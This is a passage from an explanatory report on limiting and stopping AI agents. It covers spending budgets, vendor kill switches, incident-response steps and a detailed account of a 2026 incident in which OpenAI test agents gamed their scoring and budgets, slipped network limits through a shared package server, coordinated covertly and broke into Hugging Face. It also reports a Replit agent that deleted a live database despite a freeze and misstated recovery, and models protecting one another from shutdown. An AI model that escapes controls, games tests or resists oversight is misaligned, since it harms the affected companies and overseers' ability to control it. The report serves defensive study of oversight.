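A budget can also serve as an alarm. If the payment system alerts a person when it refuses the 41st refund, detection takes about two minutes instead of 28.

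If a daily budget resets at midnight, a fault that begins two minutes earlier can cost $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 just after. A limit on spending over the previous 24 hours, recalculated continuously, prevents the second $2,000 loss.

Copies of the agent can cause larger losses. Ten copies with separate $2,000 budgets can lose $20,000. If they share one $2,000 budget, they can lose only $2,000, which they would spend in 12 seconds. But the payment system must reserve the money before it releases each payment. Otherwise, if the copies have spent $1,950 and all ten check the balance at the same instant, each sees $50 remaining and spends it, bringing the total to $2,450.

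A shared budget also lets one faulty copy use up the money that the other nine need. The shop could give each copy its own limit of $500 inside the shared $2,000, so that one faulty copy can lose at most $500 and all ten together at most $2,000. Huang and Zhou propose this kind of nesting, in which each layer can apply its own policy and the outermost layer represents the risk the organisation is prepared to bear. Sub-agents' budgets need to be nested in the same way, because an agent whose budget doesn't include its sub-agents' spending can exceed that budget by delegating.

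### When the agent can edit the budget

Suppose the $2,000 limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit. The agent has customers waiting and gets an error message about its budget, so it raises the limit to $1 million, perhaps only to finish the task. The loss then depends on the shop's other limits.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Does it still hold? | Most the shop can lose under it |
|---|---|---|---|
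| Total budget of $2,000 | The agent's own program, using the edited file | No | $1 million |
| $50 a refund, 20 refunds a minute | The payment company | Yes | $30,000 in 30 minutes |
| Credential that expires after 10 minutes | An identity service, with a person renewing it | Yes | $10,000 |
| Refund account that holds only $5,000 | The bank | Yes | $5,000 |

The maximum loss is $5,000, the smallest of the limits that still hold. It would rise to $10,000 if the account refilled automatically from the shop's main account, and to $30,000 if the agent could also renew its own credential. If the agent could also change the size and rate of refunds, it could spend the full $1 million within half an hour.

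A company can run the same exercise on a real deployment. It lists every limit, crosses out those the agent could alter with its own access, and recalculates the possible loss using only the limits that remain. It also has to cross out any limit that depends on a count the agent can alter, because an agent that can reset its recorded spending to zero can spend another $2,000 after each reset.

The six agencies tell organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend cryptographic checks on an agent's task and constraints. In one common form, a program compares a short fingerprint of the approved file with the fingerprint of the file in use. Any edit changes the fingerprint, so the program can refuse to run the agent. But an agent that could also replace the stored fingerprint, or the program that compares the two, would pass the check. The agencies ask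 for constraints "that agents cannot override" but leave each organisation to work out how to provide them.

### Harm that a spending limit misses

A budget doesn't help when a single action does the damage, such as deleting a database.

The company Replit offers an agent that builds software from a user's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported on X that the agent had deleted the live database for an application he was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

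Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the prompt, but the agent still had access to the live data. If it had only had access to a test copy, the same mistaken command would have done little harm. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which is an access cap. Lemkin was able to restore the data, although the agent had told him he could not, so the permanent damage was much smaller than it first appeared. The limits on the agent played no part in that recovery.

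Backups can allow deleted data to be restored after a delay, if the agent's credential cannot delete the backups too. When a deletion of critical records would still be irreversible, the six agencies recommend that a person approve it first. They recommend the same for system resets and for sending data out of the network. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed them, because an agent or attacker could delete logs to hide earlier actions.

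The harm from leaked data is harder to cap because it depends little on the amount leaked. A login key may be 40 characters long, so an agent limited to sending out one megabyte a day could send 25,000 of them, and even one might open the company's systems. A leak also can't be reversed, although the company can cancel a stolen key. The useful limits are on what the agent can read and where it can send data.

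Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each permitted. The refund agent could pay one person $2,000 in 40 refunds of $50, and each refund would pass the $50 check. A limit per recipient would catch this, but someone has to think of it beforehand. In a scenario from the six agencies, an agent installs security updates and has broad permission to write files. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

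The agencies suggest dividing such work among agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that acts on it, so that no single agent can both read customer records and send email. This prevents leaks only if something restricts what the Reader can pass to the Actuator. Otherwise, the two agents together can leak whatever a single agent could.

Much of this depends on sorting actions into low-risk and high-risk ones in advance. The NCSC has a framework for ranking the riskiness of automated actions in cyber defence, where the safest are often those that only advise a person. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wants more research into how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He asks, for example, whether AI could analyse a program and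 show exactly which network calls it could ever make. Until such proofs exist, the ranking depends partly on judgement, and a cap based on it will miss any risky actions wrongly ranked as low-risk.

### What tight limits cost

A limit low enough to contain a fault will sometimes block legitimate work. If the shop sells a batch of defective lamps and owes 100 customers $50 each, the agent will reach its $2,000 budget after 40 refunds, and the other 60 customers will have to wait.

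The shop could raise the budget to $5,000, which would add $3,000 to the worst loss from a fault. If it expects one such fault every two years, the increase costs up to $1,500 a year on average. If it has four bad batches a year, the lower budget delays 240 refunds a year. Raising the budget is then worthwhile if each delay costs the shop more than $6.25 in staff time and lost goodwill.

The expected number of faults is the least reliable part of this calculation. The shop may have no record of past agent failures to base it on, and if the threat is an attacker, a larger budget makes an attack more attractive. This is a reason to set the budget somewhat lower than the calculation suggests.

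Network limits cause a similar problem. An agent halfway through a repair may need a software package from a site that isn't on the allowlist. Someone has to approve the site, and a person who gets many requests a day may stop reading them. Huang and Zhou propose sending people fewer requests by applying fixed deny and allow rules first, as Claude Code does, and sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

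Tight limits can also give an agent more freedom. Huang and Zhou cite OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, which can run without step-by-step approval because its sandbox limits the damage. NVIDIA similarly notes that an agent doesn't have to keep interrupting someone for permission if the company has already allowlisted the few connections a task needs. Companies are partly choosing between limiting what an agent can reach and supervising what it does, and for routine work the limits may take less effort.

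Until security practices mature, the six agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since eliminating a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

### Who may raise a limit

An agent's needs change during a task, so someone will eventually have to raise a limit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators must decide when human approval is required, and that organisations must not delegate this decision to the agent. The agent can still request a higher limit, and the risk lies in how the organisation handles that request.

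In the case of the faulty lamps, the payment system could hold the 60 refunds and forward the request to a named employee. The employee should see details from the shop's order records rather than the agent's explanation, because an agent manipulated by an attacker may give a very convincing explanation. If the 60 orders match the faulty batch, the employee can approve an extra $3,000 for those orders alone, valid until the end of the day.

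The shop's maximum loss is then $5,000 for one day and returns to $2,000 the next. Raising the standing budget to $5,000 would have been quicker, but it would have exposed the larger sum every day afterwards. The six agencies warn about this kind of gradual growth in an agent's access. They want organisations to revoke extra rights as soon as a sub-task is finished, and to put an expiry time and a recorded chain of approvals on anything one agent delegates to another.

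Preferably, the person who approves the increase should not be the one waiting for the task to finish. A developer with a deadline has a strong incentive to approve it, and Claude Code's option to stop asking makes it easy for one hurried approval to become a lasting permission. Turner reports that the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for what agents do, which at least shows who is accountable for the higher limit.

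Lowering a limit can be much easier than raising one. The six agencies recommend systems that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A false alarm then causes some delay, but a system that could also raise limits automatically would be a target for attackers.

The six agencies accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but require a person as well for actions with high stakes. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same model, because text that deceives one may deceive the others. Another reason to doubt approval by agents is that models often protected another model from shutdown in the tests at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz.

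If nobody answers a request to change a limit, the limit should stay where it is. The agencies' default is for an agent to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is inconvenient at night, when an agent may well be working. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which sells security software, told Professional Security that deploying an agent is like taking on a user who "works nights and weekends and never asks permission". A company that wants its agents to work at night has to pay someone to answer their requests, or accept that some tasks will wait until morning.

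The six agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access in stages as it proves reliable, and reducing trust in it after anomalies. This makes sense for ordinary errors, because an agent that has paid 10,000 correct refunds probably doesn't have a bug that causes frequent errors. But as with ARYA's self-adjusting limits, an agent could behave well only until its access widens, and the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. A good record can justify a larger daily budget for the refund agent, but the refund account should still hold no more than the shop can afford to lose.

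## Kill switches sold to companies, and what stopping an agent involves

A spending limit caps how much money a faulty agent can lose, but the agent keeps running until somebody stops it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. In the second half of 2026, several security companies began selling products that they say can stop an agent with a single control.

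### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, a product that monitors a company's AI agents. CrowdStrike lists three functions:

- It stops the agent from executing.
- It keeps the agent from starting again on a chosen machine or group of machines.
- It cuts off the agent's access to the company's network.

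An authorised administrator has to trigger the switch, and the product logs every action.

At launch, the first function worked only at the gateway, a server that carries traffic between a company's agents and the AI models they use. CrowdStrike said the ability to stop an agent on the machine where it runs would follow "soon". Until then, the switch can keep an agent from receiving the model's next output, but the agent's program may keep running.

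In late November, CrowdStrike's product page *Falcon Guardian* described the kill switch only as cutting off access to chosen models and providers. It listed enforcement by type of agent as "coming soon". If a company's 20 agents all reach the same model through the gateway, blocking that model to stop one agent stops all 20. Enforcement by type would be narrower, but stopping one faulty copy of Claude Code might still stop every copy in the company.

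Other companies were already selling off switches for AI agents when George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, said that people building agents "never had the off button, and now they do" (The Indian Express, *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*). JetStream Security, whose backers include CrowdStrike's investment fund, announced a competing product in July in *JetStream Releases Surgical “AI Kill Switch” to Shut Down Individual Agents* (2026). JetStream says its switch stops a single agent by revoking that agent's access rights and leaves the others running. It also says the customer can reverse the stop, which restores the agent's access but doesn't undo what the agent did.

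Neither company cites an independent test of its switch.

### Stopping the agent and everything it started

Suppose a retailer's agent is moving customer accounts to a new billing system with the help of three sub-agents. An error makes them charge some customers twice, and at 2 p.m. an administrator decides to stop them.

She first has to identify the agent. If all the retailer's agents share one login, the billing system's log shows only that login. If she guesses, she may halt a healthy agent while the faulty one keeps charging customers. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to prepare before an incident by listing each AI system's keys, service accounts and delegated tokens, and by working out what they can isolate without breaking their live systems.

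Next, she ends the agent's process, the running program that carries out the model's requests. The operating system can do this without the agent's cooperation. If she skips this step, the program may finish a script the agent has already started, such as one that charges 5,000 accounts in turn. Pausing the process may be better, because investigators can then examine its memory.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices covering agents that take significant actions nobody instructed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they ask operators to preserve the model and its environment as evidence, as far as an investigation requires. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but much of their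 advice also suits a retailer.

The third step is to revoke the agent's credentials. Its keys stay valid after the process ends, so a sub-agent or thief with a copy could still use them. Revocation may not take effect at once, because some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking whether it was revoked. If the agent received a one-hour token at 1:50, the token could work until 2:50 unless the billing system blocks the agent's identity. If the agent worked through an employee's logged-in browser, the administrator also has to end the employee's sessions.

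Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop report lists revoking credentials among the areas that need more attention.

The three sub-agents may run as separate processes on other machines, with their own credentials. If the administrator stops only the parent, they keep charging their share of the customers. She needs a record of which agent started which, and she should block new sub-agents before stopping the existing ones, because one she hasn't reached yet could start a replacement. Afterwards, she has to check the record again in case a sub-agent started another while she was working through it.

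The fifth step is to cut the link to the model. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can cut communication with the model infrastructure as well as stop the agent's own processes. Otherwise, any sub-agent the administrator missed still receives instructions from the model. In an emergency it may make sense to cut the link first, because one action can cut off every copy that uses it.

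OpenAI put its own kill switch, Control Room, at this link. The internal system, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, gives every research job an ID, and one order blocks every model used under that ID. As Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), the model-serving software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses every request if Control Room is unavailable. OpenAI chose this point because its research code is decentralised and changes often, whereas all model output passes through a few uniform programs.

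OpenAI says stopping takes at most 35 seconds. It attributes the delay to a cache, which temporarily stores recent authorisations so that the system doesn't have to check every request afresh. It hopes to reduce the delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and that a job's program may keep running after it loses the model. The retailer's 5,000-account script would continue because it no longer needs the model.

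Cutting an agent's link to one model doesn't help much if its program can get its next instructions from another, so the network block has to cover other providers too. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot despite the restrictions on its sandbox.

### What remains after the agent stops

By 2 p.m. the agent has sent 30 charges that the payment company hasn't processed yet and scheduled another 400 for 6 p.m. If nobody deals with these in-flight actions, all 430 customers could be charged that evening. The administrator can delete the scheduled batch, but she has to ask the payment company to cancel the other 30 or refund them later. The agent may also have stopped before it received a reply for some charges. Her staff should check the payment company's records before repeating any of these, or they could charge a customer twice.

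Some unfinished work is safer to complete than to abandon. If an agent is stopped after copying an account to a new billing system but before closing it in the old one, both systems might bill the customer. A person can finish the transfer by hand.

The next step is to prevent a restart. Companies often use software that restarts a program whenever it crashes, and this software may treat a stopped agent as a crashed one. A scheduled job could also launch a new copy. CrowdStrike's block on relaunching applies to the machines the administrator selects, so a copy could still start on other machines. Even a different, healthy agent could repeat the double charges if the faulty task is still in the queue.

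An agent may also have left itself a way back. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the American agencies want operators to map and restrict such "persistence" mechanisms, which include code planted to reopen access later. They also advise suspending training or tests of similar agents in severe cases, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*

Finally, the retailer has to undo the agent's changes, or customers will remain overcharged after the agent stops. Returning the whole database to its state at noon would remove the double charges, but it would also erase two hours of genuine orders. Reversing only the agent's changes is safer, if the records are good enough to identify them. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga,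 recommends relying on logs kept by the systems that received the agent's requests and treating the agent's own account only as a claim.

Restoration has to include the agent's constraints. If the agent raised its spending limit in a settings file and the retailer restarts it with that file, the agent resumes with the higher limit. The retailer should therefore restore the file from a copy the agent could not edit. The American agencies similarly want operators to rebuild affected environments from verified versions. Before restarting an agent, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms still work.

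The vendors' descriptions of their products cover only some of these steps.

| Step | CrowdStrike | JetStream Security |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | Links activity to agents and identities | Links each action to an agent and its owner |
| End its process | Planned for the agent's own machine | Claims to shut off "the correct components" |
| Revoke its credentials | Cuts network access instead | Revokes the agent's access rights |
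| Stop its sub-agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cut its link to the model | At the gateway, by model or provider | Not mentioned |
| Deal with in-flight actions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Prevent a restart | On selected machines | Not mentioned |
| Restore what it changed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A product may do more than its announcement mentions, but a buyer should ask about the gaps. A general product is unlikely to handle in-flight actions and restoration completely, because both depend heavily on a company's own systems.

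### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms had to stop runaway software long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the order-routing system of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers. The eighth still contained a trading function that Knight no longer used, and incoming orders activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the number of shares a customer wanted. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted those shares, so the function kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the loss averages about $10 million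 a minute over that period.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, because incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident, so its technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. Disconnecting the system from the exchanges would have stopped new orders even if nobody understood the fault. Disconnecting an agent likewise requires no diagnosis, while changing its prompt or code as it runs is a repair that can spread the problem if the diagnosis is wrong.

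Knight also had a $2 million cap on total positions in the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but it had not connected the cap to any automatic control. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in short sales, together more than 3,000 times the cap.

### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. Before orders reach the market, the brokers' systems must block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes.

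The rule also requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Some brokers had let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange with little or no checking, or had relied on the customers' own checks. A customer who is losing money or in a hurry has a reason to raise the limit. Under the rule, the customer can ask for a higher limit, but the broker decides. An AI agent is in the same position if its spending limit is in a payment system it cannot edit. A broker may use another company's software for the checks if that company is independent of the customer and the broker keeps control of the settings. A narrow exception lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker.

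The rule was already in force when Knight's system failed, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under it. Knight controlled its own limits and no customer had tampered with them, but Knight had not applied them to the orders the failing system sent. Likewise, keeping a limit out of an agent's reach only helps if the system checks every payment against it.

### How ready companies are

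Vendors' surveys are a weak guide to readiness because vendors benefit from finding problems that their products solve. The 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Leon Staufer and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents, is a better source. It lists four agents that can act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the agents built with n8n. For some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

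The Index describes products as of the end of 2025, and some may have stop buttons that aren't documented. A documented button may also do very little, because ending the agent's process is only one of the eight steps in the retailer's example and may leave sub-agents running and credentials active.

CrowdStrike's own product is very new. In September 2026 the company's chief product officer, AJ Shipley, said it had no kill switch in the form customers might expect, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026).

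A company can run a drill to test how well it can stop an agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which testers order an agent to stop and then check that it has lost access to every system and is doing nothing. The agent's own report that it has stopped is not enough. The drill should include agents working as a team, because a test of one agent would miss a sub-agent that keeps running. The retailer could run the drill on a copy of its billing system and time each step.

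### Detection and false alarms

Ariel Parnes, Mitiga's chief operating officer, objects that stopping an agent is the easier part. He says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it." A security team has to notice the harm, find the agent responsible and act in time. Mitiga sells detection and response, so he has an interest in this argument, but the loss calculation supports it whenever detection takes hours and stopping takes seconds. Some agent incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for more than two months.

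But an agent can keep running after its behaviour has been detected. In the September incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A faster switch would not have resolved that uncertainty, since Control Room's 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor triggers the stop. A rule written beforehand might have resolved it, for example one that ends the run after any unapproved connection to an outside model.

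An administrator has to trigger CrowdStrike's kill switch, unlike the airbag Kurtz compares it to, which inflates automatically. The Israeli security company Check Point argues that a hijacked agent needs an automatic stop because people cannot react fast enough, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*.

Check Point also warns against stopping agents too readily. It considers hijacking much rarer than overeagerness, in which an agent that runs into an obstacle uses a tool or deletes a file it shouldn't. Stopping such an agent also stops its useful work, and if this happens often, users look for ways around the control.

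False alarms are likely because stopping an agent can be worthwhile even when a fault is improbable. Suppose each stop costs the retailer $400 in lost work and a genuine fault, if it continued, would cost $20,000. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a genuine fault is above 400 ÷ 20,000, or 2%. If the retailer stopped agents only right at that threshold, 49 stops in 50 would be false alarms. The policy would make financial sense, but employees who kept losing work might well want to switch it off.

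Check Point proposes steering as an alternative, which compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers the agent a safe way to continue. In its own experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without protection. Check Point sells security products, and these were research experiments rather than tests of a commercial product. Steering also depends on judging each action correctly, so it can fail where a spending limit would hold, and Check Point still wants a kill switch as a last resort.

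Companies can also make false alarms cheaper. If a pause saves the agent's work and a person can lift it within minutes, the cost might fall from $400 to $20. Stopping one agent instead of 20 also lowers the cost, which is the strongest argument for JetStream's approach. The company should also deny employees control of the switch, so that a frustrated user can't disable it. But employees could still move their work to an agent the company doesn't know about, which its kill switch might not reach.

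## The Hugging Face incident: stopping hundreds of agents after the fact

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July without knowing who had sent them. OpenAI realised a week later that the agents were its own.

The two main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs the events from the company's own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what the agents did and why. The METR review mainly covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked for, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review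 did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of how the company detected and stopped the agents comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

### Isolated agents that found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

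The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept looking for another way to pass. Some noticed that every sandbox got its software packages from the same internal server and began using it as a message board.

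About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents got past the limits on their network access, found login credentials that other people had exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes this as a search for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified these motives, and the researchers had no time to check its classifications closely. Many agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts to see how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader.

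The agents also developed rules for stopping each other, using words such as HOLD and VETO. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky step before going ahead. These rules gave OpenAI no control over the group.

### What stopped the agents

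Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The table shows the main warnings and responses, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to ExploitGym, and they advise that the run need not stop | None |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the package server offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds the server | Access removed |
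| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | New agents start |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Access regained |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Access widened |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents end at the same moment | Stopped, cause unknown |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | Access removed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | None |
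| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity | None |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | Stopped |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, deletes accounts they created and cuts network access | Access removed |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running | Restart prevented |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that everything running on the research model's family has shut down | Stopped |
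| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | Stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family | Stopped |

Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials and rebuild its machines, but it could not stop agents running at OpenAI. Some of them noticed that their keys no longer worked and decided to wait. Others had already returned to OpenAI's package server, where they gained administrator rights the same day.

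Wijk and colleagues could not explain why so many agents ended at once on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process killed the agents, which had not expected to run out of budget. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had ended by early that morning. With most of the group stopped, activity dropped, but the attack continued. About 23 hours later, the remaining agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

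The message board also outlasted the agents that wrote on it, and later agents found it again after 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

### How long detection took

Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came about eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after that. Detection therefore took up 98% of the time between the agents' escape and the first stop, and an instant kill switch, pressed as soon as the alert arrived, would have removed the other 2%.

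Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, and AI agents helped reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it still didn't know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had obtained and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

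Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but a search of the transcripts found at most six that considered alerting a human and none that did so. Timing may also have hindered detection, since the break-in and OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach staff within minutes on any day. Following the NCSC's advice to run early experiments during office hours would also have helped, though many of these agents ran for several days.

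Two other incidents in 2026 took longer to come to light. A June incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, became known only in August, at least a month later. Anthropic ran misconfigured evaluations from April and disclosed them in July, at least two months after they began. Detection may have come sooner in both cases, because a company may discover a problem well before it tells the public.

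Misconfiguration can be particularly hard to notice. If a sandbox's settings allow internet access by mistake, a monitor that relies on the same settings will treat the traffic as permitted. Before any agent starts, the operator can catch the mistake by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. OpenAI is now adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

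### What a network limit could have changed

A network limit can block a connection without anyone first detecting a problem. On 9 July an agent tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's controls immediately blocked it. The agent then got out through the package server, a path the limit had left open, which could reach places that the sandboxes could not.

OpenAI thought it had closed that path. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but less than two days later an agent succeeded by another method. Those failures were weak evidence that the path was closed, much as ARYA Labs' 704 refusals were weak evidence about attacks it had not thought of.

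A stronger limit would also have cut the package server off from the internet. OpenAI could have loaded it in advance with the packages the test needed, as the NCSC recommends for particularly high-risk work. The agents could then have gone on exchanging messages for weeks without reaching Hugging Face, but they could still have attacked OpenAI's own systems inside the boundary, as they did on 19 July. OpenAI now restricts high-risk work with two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster of machines, so that if one fails, the other remains in place.

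### Why limits on each agent did not limit the group

OpenAI gave each agent a budget that determined how long it could work. The agent that started the main message board got around this limit without exceeding it. When another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, the first passed on its notes so that the newcomer could take over. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents. It also had some of them find agents with little budget left and recruit them for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

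Limits on each agent's activity would have had a similar weakness. The 70,000 messages and files come to about 58 per agent over five days, or 12 a day, so a cap of 20 a day would not have affected the average agent. The group's total traffic was a better warning. On 4 July, an earlier set of agents had together overloaded the package server, and while repairing it, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken it over.

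One agent's discovery can also benefit all the others. On 10 July, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. If each agent has a probability p of making such a discovery, and the agents' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n agents makes it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. But if these measures lowered p, each agent's chance of making a shared discovery, from 10% to 0.1%, a group of 1,200 agents would still have about a 70% chance of making at least one. This calculation overstates the risk if agents running on the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

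A limit on the whole group has to apply at a point that all the agents' actions pass through, such as the package server or the network boundary. It could cap total traffic or prevent one sandbox from seeing what another has written. Separating the sandboxes this way would have removed the message board and barely affected the test, since the agents were supposed to work alone.

### Would an emergency shutdown have helped?

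A sceptic could argue that no emergency power to shut AI systems down would have prevented these incidents, and the record supports this for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time, but on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, its staff looked at the evidence and decided not to. In early July, it paused a number of evaluations. It restarted them on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for incident response had still not understood that the agents were communicating, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

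A government or other outside authority would have been in a worse position. It would not have known which company to order to stop, because nobody had connected the attack with OpenAI until 20 July. Shutting down every large AI developer over an unexplained intrusion would have been hard to justify.

The events of 19 July are good evidence that stopping the agents faster would have shortened the incidents. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets in OpenAI's systems, took full control of one of the underlying machines and created another administrator account. All of this happened more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a stop within two hours would probably have prevented it.

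OpenAI also took a long time to find everything it needed to stop, and was still finding a version of the research model's family in use nine days after it identified its agents as the attackers. An inventory of running jobs, like the one behind Control Room, would have made that search much quicker. So the sceptic is right about the attack on Hugging Face, but a faster stop would have prevented much of the damage inside OpenAI.

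The decision to stop has to be faster too. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought stopping was required. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it reached that conclusion already knowing what behaviour to look for. In the September incident at OpenAI, after the company had announced the new procedure, staff still took about two and a half hours to end the run.

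### Getting around limits and changing them

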